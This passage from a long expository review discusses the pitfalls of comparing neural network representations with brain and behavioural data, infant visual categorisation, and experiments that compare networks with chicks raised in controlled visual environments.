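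output = W₂W₁x

If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The hidden representation, however, becomes QW₁x. Distances between representations stay the same if Q only rotates them, but change if Q stretches some directions more than others.

For example, a network might have one hidden unit that is 1 for black things and 0 for white things, and another that is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. A black cat is then equally far from a white dog and a black car. If we multiply the colour unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same answers, but the cat is now ten times as far from the dog as from the car. A researcher who looked only at the dissimilarity matrix would conclude that this network groups things by colour.

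Two networks with identical hidden representations can give different answers if their output weights differ. A network's hidden representations can also change without changing its answers, even if the network is nonlinear. Braun and colleagues changed the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that sorted handwritten digits until its responses to 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Its answers to the training images stayed the same.

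Nobody expects ordinary training to produce the elephants, and Braun and colleagues identify conditions that rule them out in linear networks. The solutions to a task that best withstand random changes to the weights have a similarity matrix fixed by the training data. The training data need not fix the matrix for solutions that best withstand input noise or generalise best to new data. Common training methods tend to favour small weights, which have a similar effect to robustness against weight changes, so comparisons between normally trained networks are probably safer than the elephants suggest. But two kinds of small-weight solution can still have different matrices for the same task. A matching matrix is therefore evidence of similar function only to the extent that similar constraints shaped both systems, and that extent is largely unknown for a network and a brain.

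### Networks that tie

The third step is to attribute a higher score to a particular bias. This requires networks with different biases to get distinguishable scores, and often they don't. A comparison of 224 networks found that very different designs can score alike.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They called a network effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% interval, which they calculated by resampling the ten people. In most brain regions, several networks met this criterion. The top scorers included V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabeled video; CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text; and a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of scenes.

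This definition of a tie is loose, and scoring the networks on the same resampled people might reveal differences between some of them. But overlapping error bars alone give no basis for preferring one network's training objective to another's.

With encoding models, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, but with RSA they did not. Reaching "brain level" on an encoding score is a modest result, because a single person's recordings are noisy and so predict poorly. Höfling and colleagues note that the average of the other nine people's recordings sets a substantially higher standard.

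To separate the tied networks, the researchers added a test called alignment pattern analysis, which uses the fact that each brain region resembles some regions more than others. They measure how well a region in one person, such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matches each visual region in another person. They call the resulting list of scores the region's alignment pattern. They then make the same kind of list for a network layer and correlate the two lists. A layer that matches V1 well but matches much later areas equally well would do badly, because one person's V1 matches another person's V1 better than it matches those later areas.

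The patterns were very consistent from person to person. No network matched them as closely as people matched one another, and the V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the highest ordinary scores overall, did poorly for most regions. This is good evidence that they don't divide visual processing among regions as the brain does. It is weaker evidence about concepts, since a network could arrange objects as people do without having a counterpart to each visual area.

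### Can the analysis find the right network?

Researchers can also test the comparison method itself, using data for which they know the right answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with the THINGS odd-one-out task. They fitted a linear transformation to the representations of each of 20 vision networks so that it predicted people's choices as well as possible. They also adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match that of people, who agreed with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

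Avitan and Golan then used one network in place of the human participants to generate artificial choices. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked which predicted new ones best. If the method worked, it would be the network that had generated the data. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size, using every network as the generator in turn.

With a few thousand choices, the method identified the network that had generated the data less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It succeeded less than half the time with 100,000 choices and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. It often picked one version of CLIP when another network had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

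Avitan and Golan added ten more networks to the set and checked whether the best-fitting network at least had the right kind of bias. It shared the type of training objective with the network that generated the data 73.7% of the time, and the type of architecture (convolutional network or transformer) 70.3% of the time. Errors this frequent are a serious problem for inferring a bias from the best-fitting network. The inference is harder still in real studies, because the human visual system is not among the candidates.

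The main cause was the fitting, which moved the networks' representations towards the same human-like arrangement and so removed differences between them. With less fitting, the method identified the generator more often, but the networks predicted human choices less well. This supports the earlier advice to compare networks without refitting when studying their biases. The simulations covered only odd-one-out choices, so they don't show how large the problem is for brain recordings.

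In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment to test which visual features drive one of Brain-Score's predictions of brain recordings. They concluded that good predictions are a poor measure of alignment.

### How defenders reply

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer many of the commentaries that other researchers published on the criticism. Love and Mok see little point in falsifying models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete, and would rather ask which available model is most probable given the data. Wichmann and his co-authors hold that a good account of vision needs both prediction and explanation. Several commentators also object to abandoning deep networks, which Bowers and colleagues say they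 never proposed.

Love and Mok's reply is reasonable if the aim is to choose a working model of vision. It doesn't help much in finding which bias causes a resemblance, because the most probable of several models can still match people for the wrong reason. Replies about better tests are more useful for that.

One check is to run controlled experiments on networks, as psychologists do on people. Bowers and colleagues accept that networks sometimes do well in them. They cite work on illusions of gloss, in which networks trained without labels made human-like errors and networks trained with labels didn't. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that changing the energy of images, roughly the strength of the visual signal, affected networks' behaviour in the same way as people's. One explanation it considers is that the images produce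 this similarity, rather than any mechanism inside the network. So even a controlled experiment needs to compare networks with and without the bias in question.

Using several measures also helps. For example, Höfling and colleagues found that encoding scores had reached their reference level but RSA scores hadn't. However, most measures share the weakness of giving more influence to features with more variance, and Lampinen and colleagues doubt that changing the measure alone will solve this problem.

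New stimuli are a stronger remedy, especially if the researcher chooses them because the candidate networks disagree about them. Avitan and Golan recommend this. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for RSA studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. For example, swapping the grass and the tarmac distinguishes two networks that no amount of extra data on the original photographs could distinguish.

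Some defenders propose causal tests. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in a network layer with a transformed version of the brain activity that the same picture had produced. The network still recognised objects more often than chance would predict, which they took as evidence of similar representations. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They also argue that the transformation could turn brain signals about shape into network signals about texture, in which case the confound would remain.

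Causal tests within a network are more convincing. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activity along the direction that encoded the hard feature. The network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same. This shows that the network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. But the researchers knew which feature to look for. An experiment that changes only the features RSA has already revealed can miss others.

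### A checklist for reading a study

- Look at the pictures and ask whether background, colour or texture alone could produce the human matrix. A good study reports how well such a simple feature scores, and how well an untrained network scores.
- Check whether the result holds for pictures that separate the likely confounds, or at least for pictures within one broad category.
- Find out whether the researchers fitted weights to the human data. If they did, look for a simulation that shows their method can identify the right network.
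- Make sure that the networks differ only in the bias under discussion, and that the difference in score is larger than the spread between training runs of the same network.
- If a paper claims "human-level" or "brain-level" similarity, check whether the standard is one other person or the average of many.
- Look for a test of how the network sorts new cases. Without one, the study supports a claim about similarity structure or brain activity, and its claim about concepts is still a guess.

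## What infants' categories look like in the first year

Infants' categories give a better idea than adults' of the biases people start with, because years of language and schooling have shaped how adults sort things. Babies can't name pictures or follow instructions, so researchers have to infer their categories from where the babies look or from their brain activity.

### Methods for children who can't speak

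*From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* describes the familiarisation study, in which a baby sees a series of objects from one category, such as cats, and then two new objects, such as another cat and a dog. Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, so if she looks longer at the dog, she has grouped the new cat with the earlier ones. This tests generalisation directly. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because she may not distinguish the two objects or may find them equally interesting. Longer looking at the dog also doesn't prove that she had the category before the study, since she could have formed it from the pictures she had just seen.

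Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, showed infants pairs of pictures from eight categories without a familiarisation phase. They treated the difference in looking time as a measure of how different the two objects seemed to the infants. They arranged these differences in a dissimilarity matrix and compared it with adult brain data using representational similarity analysis (RSA). The method can miss a distinction between two objects that attract infants equally. Infants who separated two broad groups in this study also preferred one of them, so infants may make other distinctions without preferring to look at either group.

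Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It times brain responses to within milliseconds but locates them poorly. Several infant studies use a fast stream of pictures in which every fifth one comes from a different category. At six pictures a second, a brain that registers the change responds 1.2 times a second, in addition to following the rhythm of the pictures. The baby only has to watch, and short recordings are enough. However, a baby may miss a category when each picture lasts a fifth of a second but recognise it when a picture stays up for three seconds.

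fMRI locates activity to within a few millimetres, even on the underside of the brain, where much of ventral visual cortex lies. But it is slow, and the baby has to stay awake, contented and nearly still inside the scanner. Researchers throw out the scans with too much movement and average over many babies, so they mostly see what babies have in common. Neither EEG nor fMRI can show that a baby uses a distinction to sort anything.

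### Faces at birth

*Origins of Knowledge* reports that within hours of birth, babies follow a moving face-like pattern, with two spots for eyes above one for a mouth, better than a scrambled or upside-down version. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) attributes this to an innate detector for that arrangement, which Morton and Johnson proposed and called Conspec.

*Face Processing in Early Development* outlines a rival explanation, that the eye is more sensitive to the upper part of the visual field. Newborns would then prefer any pattern with more elements in its top half, and one study found that they do, whether or not the pattern is a face. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that EEG recordings from babies one to four days old showed a response to face-like patterns but no general bias towards top-heavy ones.

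The evidence for some inborn bias is strong, since these babies had hardly seen a face, but researchers haven't settled how specific the bias is to faces. Preferring faces is also different from having a category for them. The 4-month-olds in Spriet and colleagues' study looked longer at human faces than at anything else, yet their looking times differed as much between two faces as between a face and another object.

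### From broad to narrow categories

*The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* reviews studies in which 2-month-olds familiarised with mammals treated a new mammal as familiar and furniture as new. Two-month-olds familiarised with cats did not distinguish a new cat from a dog, rabbit or elephant. Three-month-olds separated animals from vehicles, even when they saw only moving dots.

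Spriet and colleagues tested infants without familiarisation. In their first experiment, 4-month-olds showed no categories and looked longer at whichever picture was larger, more compact and less elongated. Ten-month-olds separated animate from inanimate objects. By 19 months, infants also separated humans from other animals and picked out narrower groups, such as animal faces and small natural objects. The 4- and 10-month-olds didn't differ significantly on the animate–inanimate distinction, however, and a new group of 24 babies of the younger age made it when every object had the same number of pixels. This suggests that the younger babies' attraction to large pictures had hidden the distinction in the first experiment, so the results don't show that it first appears between 4 and 10 months.

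The ages also depend on the task, though the order, from broad to narrow, is more consistent. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reports that 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses in a test that records which toys a child touches in succession. But Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) cite looking studies in which infants between 4 and 10 months distinguished cats from dogs (*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*).

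Animacy also comes to involve more than appearance. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, babies watched a shadow move like an animal or like an inanimate object, then looked longer if the object that appeared didn't fit the movement. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, Anderson, Meagher and colleagues (2018) used unfamiliar objects that looked different outside but had the same insides. Babies grouped the objects together if the objects had eyes, but not if they had plastic spoons on top or nothing added. Still photographs contain very little information about movement or insides, so a network trained only on photographs could match at most part of infants' concept of animacy.

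### Category structure in the brain at two months

For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned awake infants at about two months and again at about nine months. They obtained usable data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, and scanned 17 adults for comparison. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cat, crab, bird, squirrel, rubber duck, dishware, food, towel, fence, supermarket shelves, shopping cart and tree. Each picture appeared for three seconds, doubling in size to hold the infants' attention, while nursery rhymes played.

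The researchers correlated the activity pattern that each picture produced in one baby with the patterns that all the pictures produced in another, then averaged the results over 14,108 pairs of scans. After removing what could be explained by differences in size, elongation, colour and compactness, they compared the resulting matrix with a model in which things are similar if they are both animate or both inanimate. In the later part of ventral visual cortex, the correlation with this model was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

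Activity at two months also grouped the three pictures of each category together, even though the pictures showed different examples from different viewpoints. The division between large and small inanimate objects was weaker, at 0.09, 0.30 and 0.26 for the three ages. The noise ceiling in this region rose from 0.74 to 0.88 between two and nine months, so cleaner data can explain only a small part of the increase for animacy. The main findings also held in a smaller set of scans with little head movement.

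In adults, lateral occipital cortex, on the side of the brain, responds strongly to objects. In infants it showed no category or animacy structure. When the researchers split the 2-month-olds into two halves, the halves' matrices for this region correlated at only 0.03, compared with 0.96 for adults. Poor signal probably doesn't explain this, because the signal was about as steady there as in early visual cortex, where the matrices were very reliable. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the infants' lateral region didn't respond to the differences between the pictures. But it may have responded to them differently in each baby, which averaging across pairs of babies would hide. Either way, categories in ventral cortex don't seem to depend on a mature lateral region, even though that region comes earlier in the processing chain.

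The researchers also ran the 36 pictures through AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers. At every age, the version trained on labelled photographs matched the brain data better than the untrained version. A self-supervised version gave similar results. Ventral cortex matched the deep layers best in both infants and adults.

The study's design limits what it can show about animacy. The researchers chose the pictures partly because they produced strong and easily separable responses in adults, so ordinary pictures might produce less distinct categories. The rubber duck grouped with the animals at every age, and the researchers counted it as animate when they mapped the categories, so "animate" here may mean little more than looking like an animal. The four simple measures can't account for everything that makes animals look alike, such as fur, curved outlines and faces.

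The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. O'Doherty and colleagues resampled pairs of scans rather than babies, even though each scan of a 2-month-old belongs to about 167 pairs. The interval for animacy at two months, 0.16 to 0.23, also ignores uncertainty from the choice of pictures. The rise to 0.55 would probably remain if both problems were fixed, but another set of pictures could easily change the figure at two months.

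### What the match with a trained network means

The AlexNet result shows that training on images can produce features like those in a 2-month-old's ventral cortex, but not that the baby learned them. Evolution can adapt a visual system to the same regularities that training finds. O'Doherty and colleagues give the example of cells in the retina, whose wiring detects edges and suits the statistics of natural scenes. Networks learn edge filters from photographs, but this is no evidence that each baby learns the wiring of her retina.

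The comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule out innate categories either. It shows that AlexNet's architecture with random weights is a worse match, but nativists don't claim that a baby's brain starts with random weights. Testing their view would require a network with the proposed innate structure built in. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of sight or a mechanism present from birth is responsible, and suggest that innate responsiveness to categories may work together with learning.

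### Why some EEG studies find categories later

Yan and colleagues tested 45 infants between 3 and 15 months old, some of them at several ages. The infants saw grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars, with a new picture every 0.233 seconds. At 3 to 4 months, their brains responded strongly to the pictures in general, but the only category response was a weak one to cars. Responses to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and responses to limbs, corridors and characters at 6 to 8 months. The researchers take this as evidence that infants learn their categories.

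O'Doherty and colleagues showed each picture for about 13 times as long as Yan and colleagues did, which may explain part of the conflict with the fMRI results. *Slow vision as a developmental feature* (Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo, 2026) reports five experiments with 160 infants, in which 4-month-olds categorised objects seven times more slowly than adults, and 9-month-olds three times more slowly.

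Pace can't be the whole explanation, because another EEG study found categories at 4 months with an even faster stream of pictures. Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen (2024), in *The Development of Global-Level Categorization*, showed six pictures a second to 69 infants aged 4, 7 and 11 months. As a group, the infants responded to changes between living and non-living things, and responded less to scrambled pictures that kept some of the same low-level properties. The researchers report no development over the first year, but their evidence against an effect of age was weak. Only 6 of the 24 youngest infants individually showed a significant response over the back of the head.

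The categories and pictures probably matter too. Living and non-living things are broader groups than limbs or corridors, and Yan and colleagues matched their pictures closely for brightness and contrast, which removes cues babies might use. O'Doherty and colleagues add that the late timetable may come from lateral cortex, which EEG can't separate well from ventral cortex. This is plausible because Yan and colleagues measured category responses at electrodes over the sides of the brain. A direct test would use both methods with the same babies, pictures and pace.

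Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022), in *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, recorded EEG from 40 infants aged 6 to 8 months as they looked at toys, bodies, houses and faces for two seconds each. Only the middle layers of VGG-19, another convolutional network, matched the infants' data, while layers at every depth matched the adults'. This suggests that infants' categories rely on simpler features than adults' do, which conflicts with the fMRI study's finding of a match with deep layers at just two months. The fMRI study is the better guide to ventral cortex because its 36 pictures make 630 pairs. The EEG study's four categories make only six, so each layer's score depends on how six numbers are ranked.

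### Built in or learned

The nativist argument starts from how early the categories appear. In the lecture *Modelling Infant Development*, O'Doherty (2026) summarises Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants are born with knowledge of domains that mattered in evolution. On this view, two months is too short a time to learn categories from such poor input, since young babies have blurry vision, spend most of their time on their backs and see few different objects.

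The weakest premise is that this input is too poor, because blurred images still contain a lot of information about categories. When Yan and colleagues blurred their pictures to match the vision of 3-month-olds, adults could still easily tell the categories apart. Some nativist claims also go well beyond the data. CNRS's *What lies behind a baby’s eyes* says Spriet and colleagues' experiments show that people are born with a brain organisation predisposed to represent categories important for survival, but the youngest babies in those experiments were four months old.

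Empiricists reply that babies' experience is highly structured and that babies learn from it quickly. Head-mounted camera recordings cited by Yan and colleagues show faces in about 25% of what babies see in their first three months and hands in under 10%. By 12 to 15 months, each accounts for about 20%. Brain responses to faces also appear before responses to limbs, as expected if babies learn these categories from what they see. Self-supervised networks show that a learner can get useful categories from unlabeled images.

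A learning account assumes that babies can learn fast enough from what they see, which is doubtful. Faces are common, but they are also important in evolution, so nativists would also expect them to come first. Few 2-month-olds have seen a crab or a squirrel, so any features they learned that group pictures of crabs must have come from seeing other things. AlexNet's training doesn't settle whether this is possible, because it used a large collection of sharp photographs. O’Doherty points out a similar mismatch in work with more realistic training data, where the video comes from a child aged 6 to 25 months and the brain data come from 2-month-olds. A fairer test would train a network on what babies see in their first two months.

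For now, newborns' attraction to face-like patterns is good evidence for some built-in bias. The large increase in animacy structure between two and nine months suggests that experience also matters a lot, although the brain also matures over those months. The origin of the structure at two months is still unknown.

### What a human-like network should reproduce

Whatever the origin of infants' categories, a network that develops as people do should separate animals from inanimate objects before it separates cats from dogs. Researchers should test this on new pictures at several points in training, because a fully trained network may make both distinctions. The division by animacy should appear early and become much stronger with training. It should also hold when the pictures match in size and shape, and the network should group different examples of a category across viewpoints. O'Doherty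 and colleagues have published their matrices for all three ages, so researchers can compare a network's development with them directly.

The network should do this without labels, since 2-month-olds don't understand category names, and ideally with no more visual experience than a baby gets. Before it is trained on faces, a model of newborns should also respond more to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one. The test should include top-heavy patterns that don't resemble faces, because a network that responds just as strongly to those has a more general bias toward top-heavy patterns.

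Animals look alike in many ways, so passing the animacy test is only weak evidence of a human-like bias. Failing it is more informative, because a network that learns to tell cats from dogs while still grouping cats with furniture is developing differently from human infants.

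## Comparing networks with newly hatched chicks and other animals

When a two-month-old's brain groups animals together, the cause could be the brain she was born with or what she has seen since. These causes are hard to separate in human babies because nobody can control everything a baby sees. Controlled rearing can separate them in animals, because the experimenter decides everything an animal sees from birth or hatching. If an animal has never seen anything, its preferences can't depend on visual experience. If two groups grow up alike except for what they see, a later difference between them comes from what they saw. A researcher can also train a network on the same sights as an animal, so that any remaining difference between the two suggests a difference in the learners themselves.

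Few species are suitable. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, point out that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and watching a parent move could teach them how an object's appearance changes. Chicks walk on their first day and feed themselves. They also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see soon after hatching and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore find out what a chick recognises without training it, by tracking where it goes.

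A chick that hatches in darkness may still have learned something, because its retina produces waves of spontaneous activity before hatching, and these could shape its visual system. Controlled rearing isolates everything the chick has at hatching, whether it comes from genes or from this early activity.

### A week with one object

Most of the comparisons with networks use an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one to its own white chamber, 66 by 42 centimetres, with a screen at each end. He fed them grain because a heap of grain, unlike a solid object, doesn't keep a fixed shape. For a week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one about eight centimetres long. It turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds and changed screens every two hours.

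In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute trial every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. Wood showed the chick's object from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, and tested each range 14 times. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object.

This test was hard because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoints at which the chick had seen its own object in the first week, as Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched the training images more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did. A chick that went to the closest match would usually have been wrong, yet 87% of the chicks in their analysis reliably chose their own object.

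Wood and Wood later gave ten chicks much less to learn from. They saw only three still images of an object, which changed once a second and covered 30 degrees. When shown the object from new viewpoints, the chicks chose correctly on 59% of trials, slightly above chance.

These experiments test whether a chick recognises one object from different sides. Concepts of objects require this ability, but they also have to cover different objects of the same kind, which these experiments don't test.

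### Networks in a copy of the chamber

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent walked to random places while looking at the object, then turned its head in every direction. Its camera recorded 10,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions in the chick experiment. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on these images, starting from random weights.

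The study tested five self-supervised methods. An autoencoder and a variational autoencoder learned to compress each image and reconstruct it. SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins learned by matching altered copies of the same image.

After training each network, the researchers froze it and added a readout, a single layer of weights that learned from labelled images to tell the two objects apart. They trained the readout on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% for the variational autoencoder to 82.6% for SimCLR, compared with 50% for guessing.

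Untrained networks also did better than chance, and deeper ones did better than shallow ones. The table gives the accuracy of three convolutional networks before and after training.

| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network could do much of the task before training, because convolution suits images and the readout could pick out useful features. The four-layer network is better evidence of learning because it performed close to chance before training.

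That network learned from the order of the images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, give the objective for a transformer. If zₜ is the network's representation of frame t, training reduces

loss = −log { [exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

Here s measures how similar two representations are, τ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum runs over all the other frames in the batch. The loss falls as a frame becomes more similar to the next two frames and less similar to the rest. With ten other frames, the loss is 1.61 if all ten are equally similar to frame t. It falls to 0.59 if the next two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other eight 0.1. Successive frames usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so the network learns to treat those views alike without labels or altered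 copies.

Transformers trained this way did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest was less accurate than the others. Convolutional networks with the same objective beat the transformers by 7.3%, and their lead over a transformer that learned to fill in hidden parts of a video was 19.6%. So the transformers' weaker assumptions about space made them somewhat less accurate but didn't prevent them from learning the task.

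### Which networks made the chicks' errors

Two learners can be equally accurate overall but find different viewpoints hard, so Pandey and colleagues (2024) correlated each network's accuracy across the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average accuracy. The chicks' pattern was consistent, with an average reliability of 0.84 between random halves of the group. The convolutional networks that learned from time matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical single chick did. So did all the transformers except the smallest.

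This is a fairly easy standard, because each chick had only 14 trials per viewpoint range and its individual pattern is noisy. The researchers also reported the comparison only for networks that learned from time, so it doesn't show whether networks trained on still images would have matched the chicks as well.

The animals provide better evidence that time matters. Chicks raised with an object that moves too fast form a representation distorted in the direction of the motion, and don't recognise it from new viewpoints. Chicks also do badly if the object's appearance changes abruptly. The 59% score with three still images suggests that smooth motion helps a great deal but some recognition can develop without it.

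*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested the role of time in networks by shuffling their training frames. The researchers simulated another chick experiment, in which the only object had two faces with different shapes and colours, and measured how similarly the networks represented 16 new objects. In an untrained transformer with six attention heads, objects of the same colour had an average similarity of 0.90 and objects of the same shape only 0.07. After training on frames in their original order, the figures were 0.06 for colour and 0.84 for shape. After training on shuffled frames, they were 0.48 for colour and 0.36 for shape. A convolutional network also grouped objects by colour after training on shuffled frames.

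Shuffling the frames removes information about time, but it also trains the network to match arbitrary views, because the objective still rewards it for representing neighbouring frames similarly. The result therefore shows that this objective requires real continuity, but another objective might learn shape from the same images in any order. Continuity alone also wasn't enough. Training included random changes to the images, and in a separate experiment with video from people's head-mounted cameras, transformers kept grouping by colour unless those changes altered or removed colour.

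### Agents that also had to act

The networks in these experiments received images that someone else had collected. Pak and colleagues instead put learning agents into the virtual chamber. Each agent had a small convolutional network for vision and a second network that chose whether to move, turn or stay still. The researchers trained 312 agents using three reward schemes and tested them on the chicks' task.

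All the chicks had imprinted, spending on average 88% of their time near their object when the other screen was blank. Only 37% of the agents imprinted. 5% of the agents recognised the object across viewpoints, compared with 87% of the chicks. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which appeared from the familiar viewpoints, so they seem to have learned the view rather than the object. The agents also differed widely from one another, although they had the same architecture and surroundings.

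Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem is in the parts of the agents that handle memory, decisions and action, because similar convolutional networks had learned useful features in the same chamber. That is plausible, but the agents' visual networks may also have been too weak. They had only two convolutional layers and didn't learn from the objectives that had worked for the passive networks.

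Another problem is that all three reward schemes rewarded the agent for new or unpredictable input, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out something familiar. An agent could recognise the object and still have no reason to stay near it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents didn't behave like chicks, but weak evidence about what they could recognise.

### Help from the readout

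The passive networks had an advantage over both the chicks and the agents. Their readout learned from labelled test images of both objects, while each chick had seen only one object, without labels. The readout also learned both objects from many viewpoints. This removes a difficulty in the chicks' test, where the wrong object appears from the familiar side.

Pandey and colleagues reply that a linear readout adds nothing to the frozen network and only measures how well its features already separate the objects. This is a fair defence of the claim that the features exist, but it doesn't show that a network would use them to choose the right object, as the chicks did. The high scores of untrained networks show how much a readout can do even without trained features.

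The researchers also trained the readout on a single viewpoint range, and it performed well above chance on the other 11. This is closer to the chick's situation, but the readout still needed labelled images of the unfamiliar object.

Their best answer is a test without labels. They added a decoder that learned to reconstruct images of the one familiar object, then measured its errors on both objects. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers had lower errors for the familiar object, which counted as recognition.

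The effect was small, though. For the convolutional network, the reported statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, comparing the errors for one random image of each object would identify the familiar object about 57% of the time. Averaging over many images, as a chick might during a 20-minute trial, could improve accuracy. A useful next experiment would score this decoder trial by trial, with the unfamiliar object always shown from the familiar viewpoints.

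### Whose views did the networks see?

A virtual agent that stared at an object and turned its head on a schedule didn't see what a chick sees. Its images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and it never saw its own wings or feet. Chicks also choose where to look, which may make learning easier.

Pandey and colleagues say they wanted to cover the views available in the chamber rather than reproduce a particular chick's experience. They suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head movements in future work. Their simulations can therefore show that the chamber contains enough information for a network to learn from, but not that chicks learn from the same views.

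The amount of training is also hard to compare. The researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week. The largest training set had only 80,000 images, but the networks went through it 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

The exact views may not matter much for accuracy. When the researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from people's head-mounted cameras, some did better than with the chamber images and some did worse, but overall accuracy was similar. This makes the imperfect simulation less worrying. It also makes a high score on this test weak evidence that a network learned as a chick does, because quite different experience leads to much the same score.

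Wood originally concluded that newborn brains contain inherent machinery for recognising objects from any viewpoint. Pandey and colleagues now argue that a general ability to learn from time is enough. The results from their networks support the claim that it could be enough, but don't rule out that chicks also have more specific machinery.

### Chicks that grew up with line drawings

Chicks' failures can help distinguish between models that all succeed on the standard test. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised chicks with moving line drawings, which have outlines but no colour, texture or shading inside them. They then tested whether the chicks could recognise the same drawings from new viewpoints.

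All 11 chicks raised with solid-looking objects succeeded. Only 4 of the 12 raised with drawings did, and those 12 were at chance as a group. However, chicks raised with one of the two drawings did better than chance. In a second experiment, the objects turned through a full circle, so the chicks saw many more views. All ten chicks raised with solid-looking objects succeeded, but only one of the ten raised with drawings did.

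The drawings in these experiments also attracted the chicks less strongly, and a weaker attachment could lower the scores even if recognition were no worse. A third experiment controlled for this with flat red shapes, either filled in or in outline. Chicks became equally attached to both kinds. Eight of 12 chicks recognised the filled shapes, but only one of 10 recognised the outlines.

Wood and Wood conclude that object recognition requires experience with surfaces. Their evidence is strong for the conditions they tested, but the conclusion may be too general, since each chick saw only one object or four flat shapes. They acknowledge that a chick might see the difference between two drawings without preferring either. Tests with food rewards could settle whether this happens.

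The finding adds a second requirement for a network meant to model a newly hatched chick, which is that it should learn to recognise solid-looking objects but fail to learn from drawings alone. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, a 2024 paper from the same laboratory, reports that transformers that learn from time show this pattern. According to the laboratory's 2025 paper, convolutional networks don't. So convolutional networks aren't necessarily the better model of a chick, even though they were more accurate on the original task.

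### Birds, rats and people

Although a chick's brain lacks the layered cortex of a mammal's, Wood and Wood argue that the two brains' circuits for processing sensory input are homologous, meaning they descend from a common ancestor. The circuits have similar cell types, connections and patterns of gene expression, and cells in part of the chick's visual system respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in a cat's or monkey's visual cortex do.

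This makes chicks a reasonable source of hypotheses about early visual learning, but it doesn't show that human babies learn in the same way or start with the same preferences. A chick has to follow its mother soon after hatching, while a baby is carried for months.

Visual continuity seems to matter for rats as well as birds. In work that Wood and Wood cite, young rats that saw only films with scrambled frames developed fewer complex cells, which respond to an edge even when it shifts slightly. Rats are also hard for networks to match. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* found that matching rats' accuracy took at least half the layers of VGG-16, and that even its deepest layers didn't recognise objects as well as the rats did when their appearance changed.

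### Built-in categories in chicks, monkeys and pigeons

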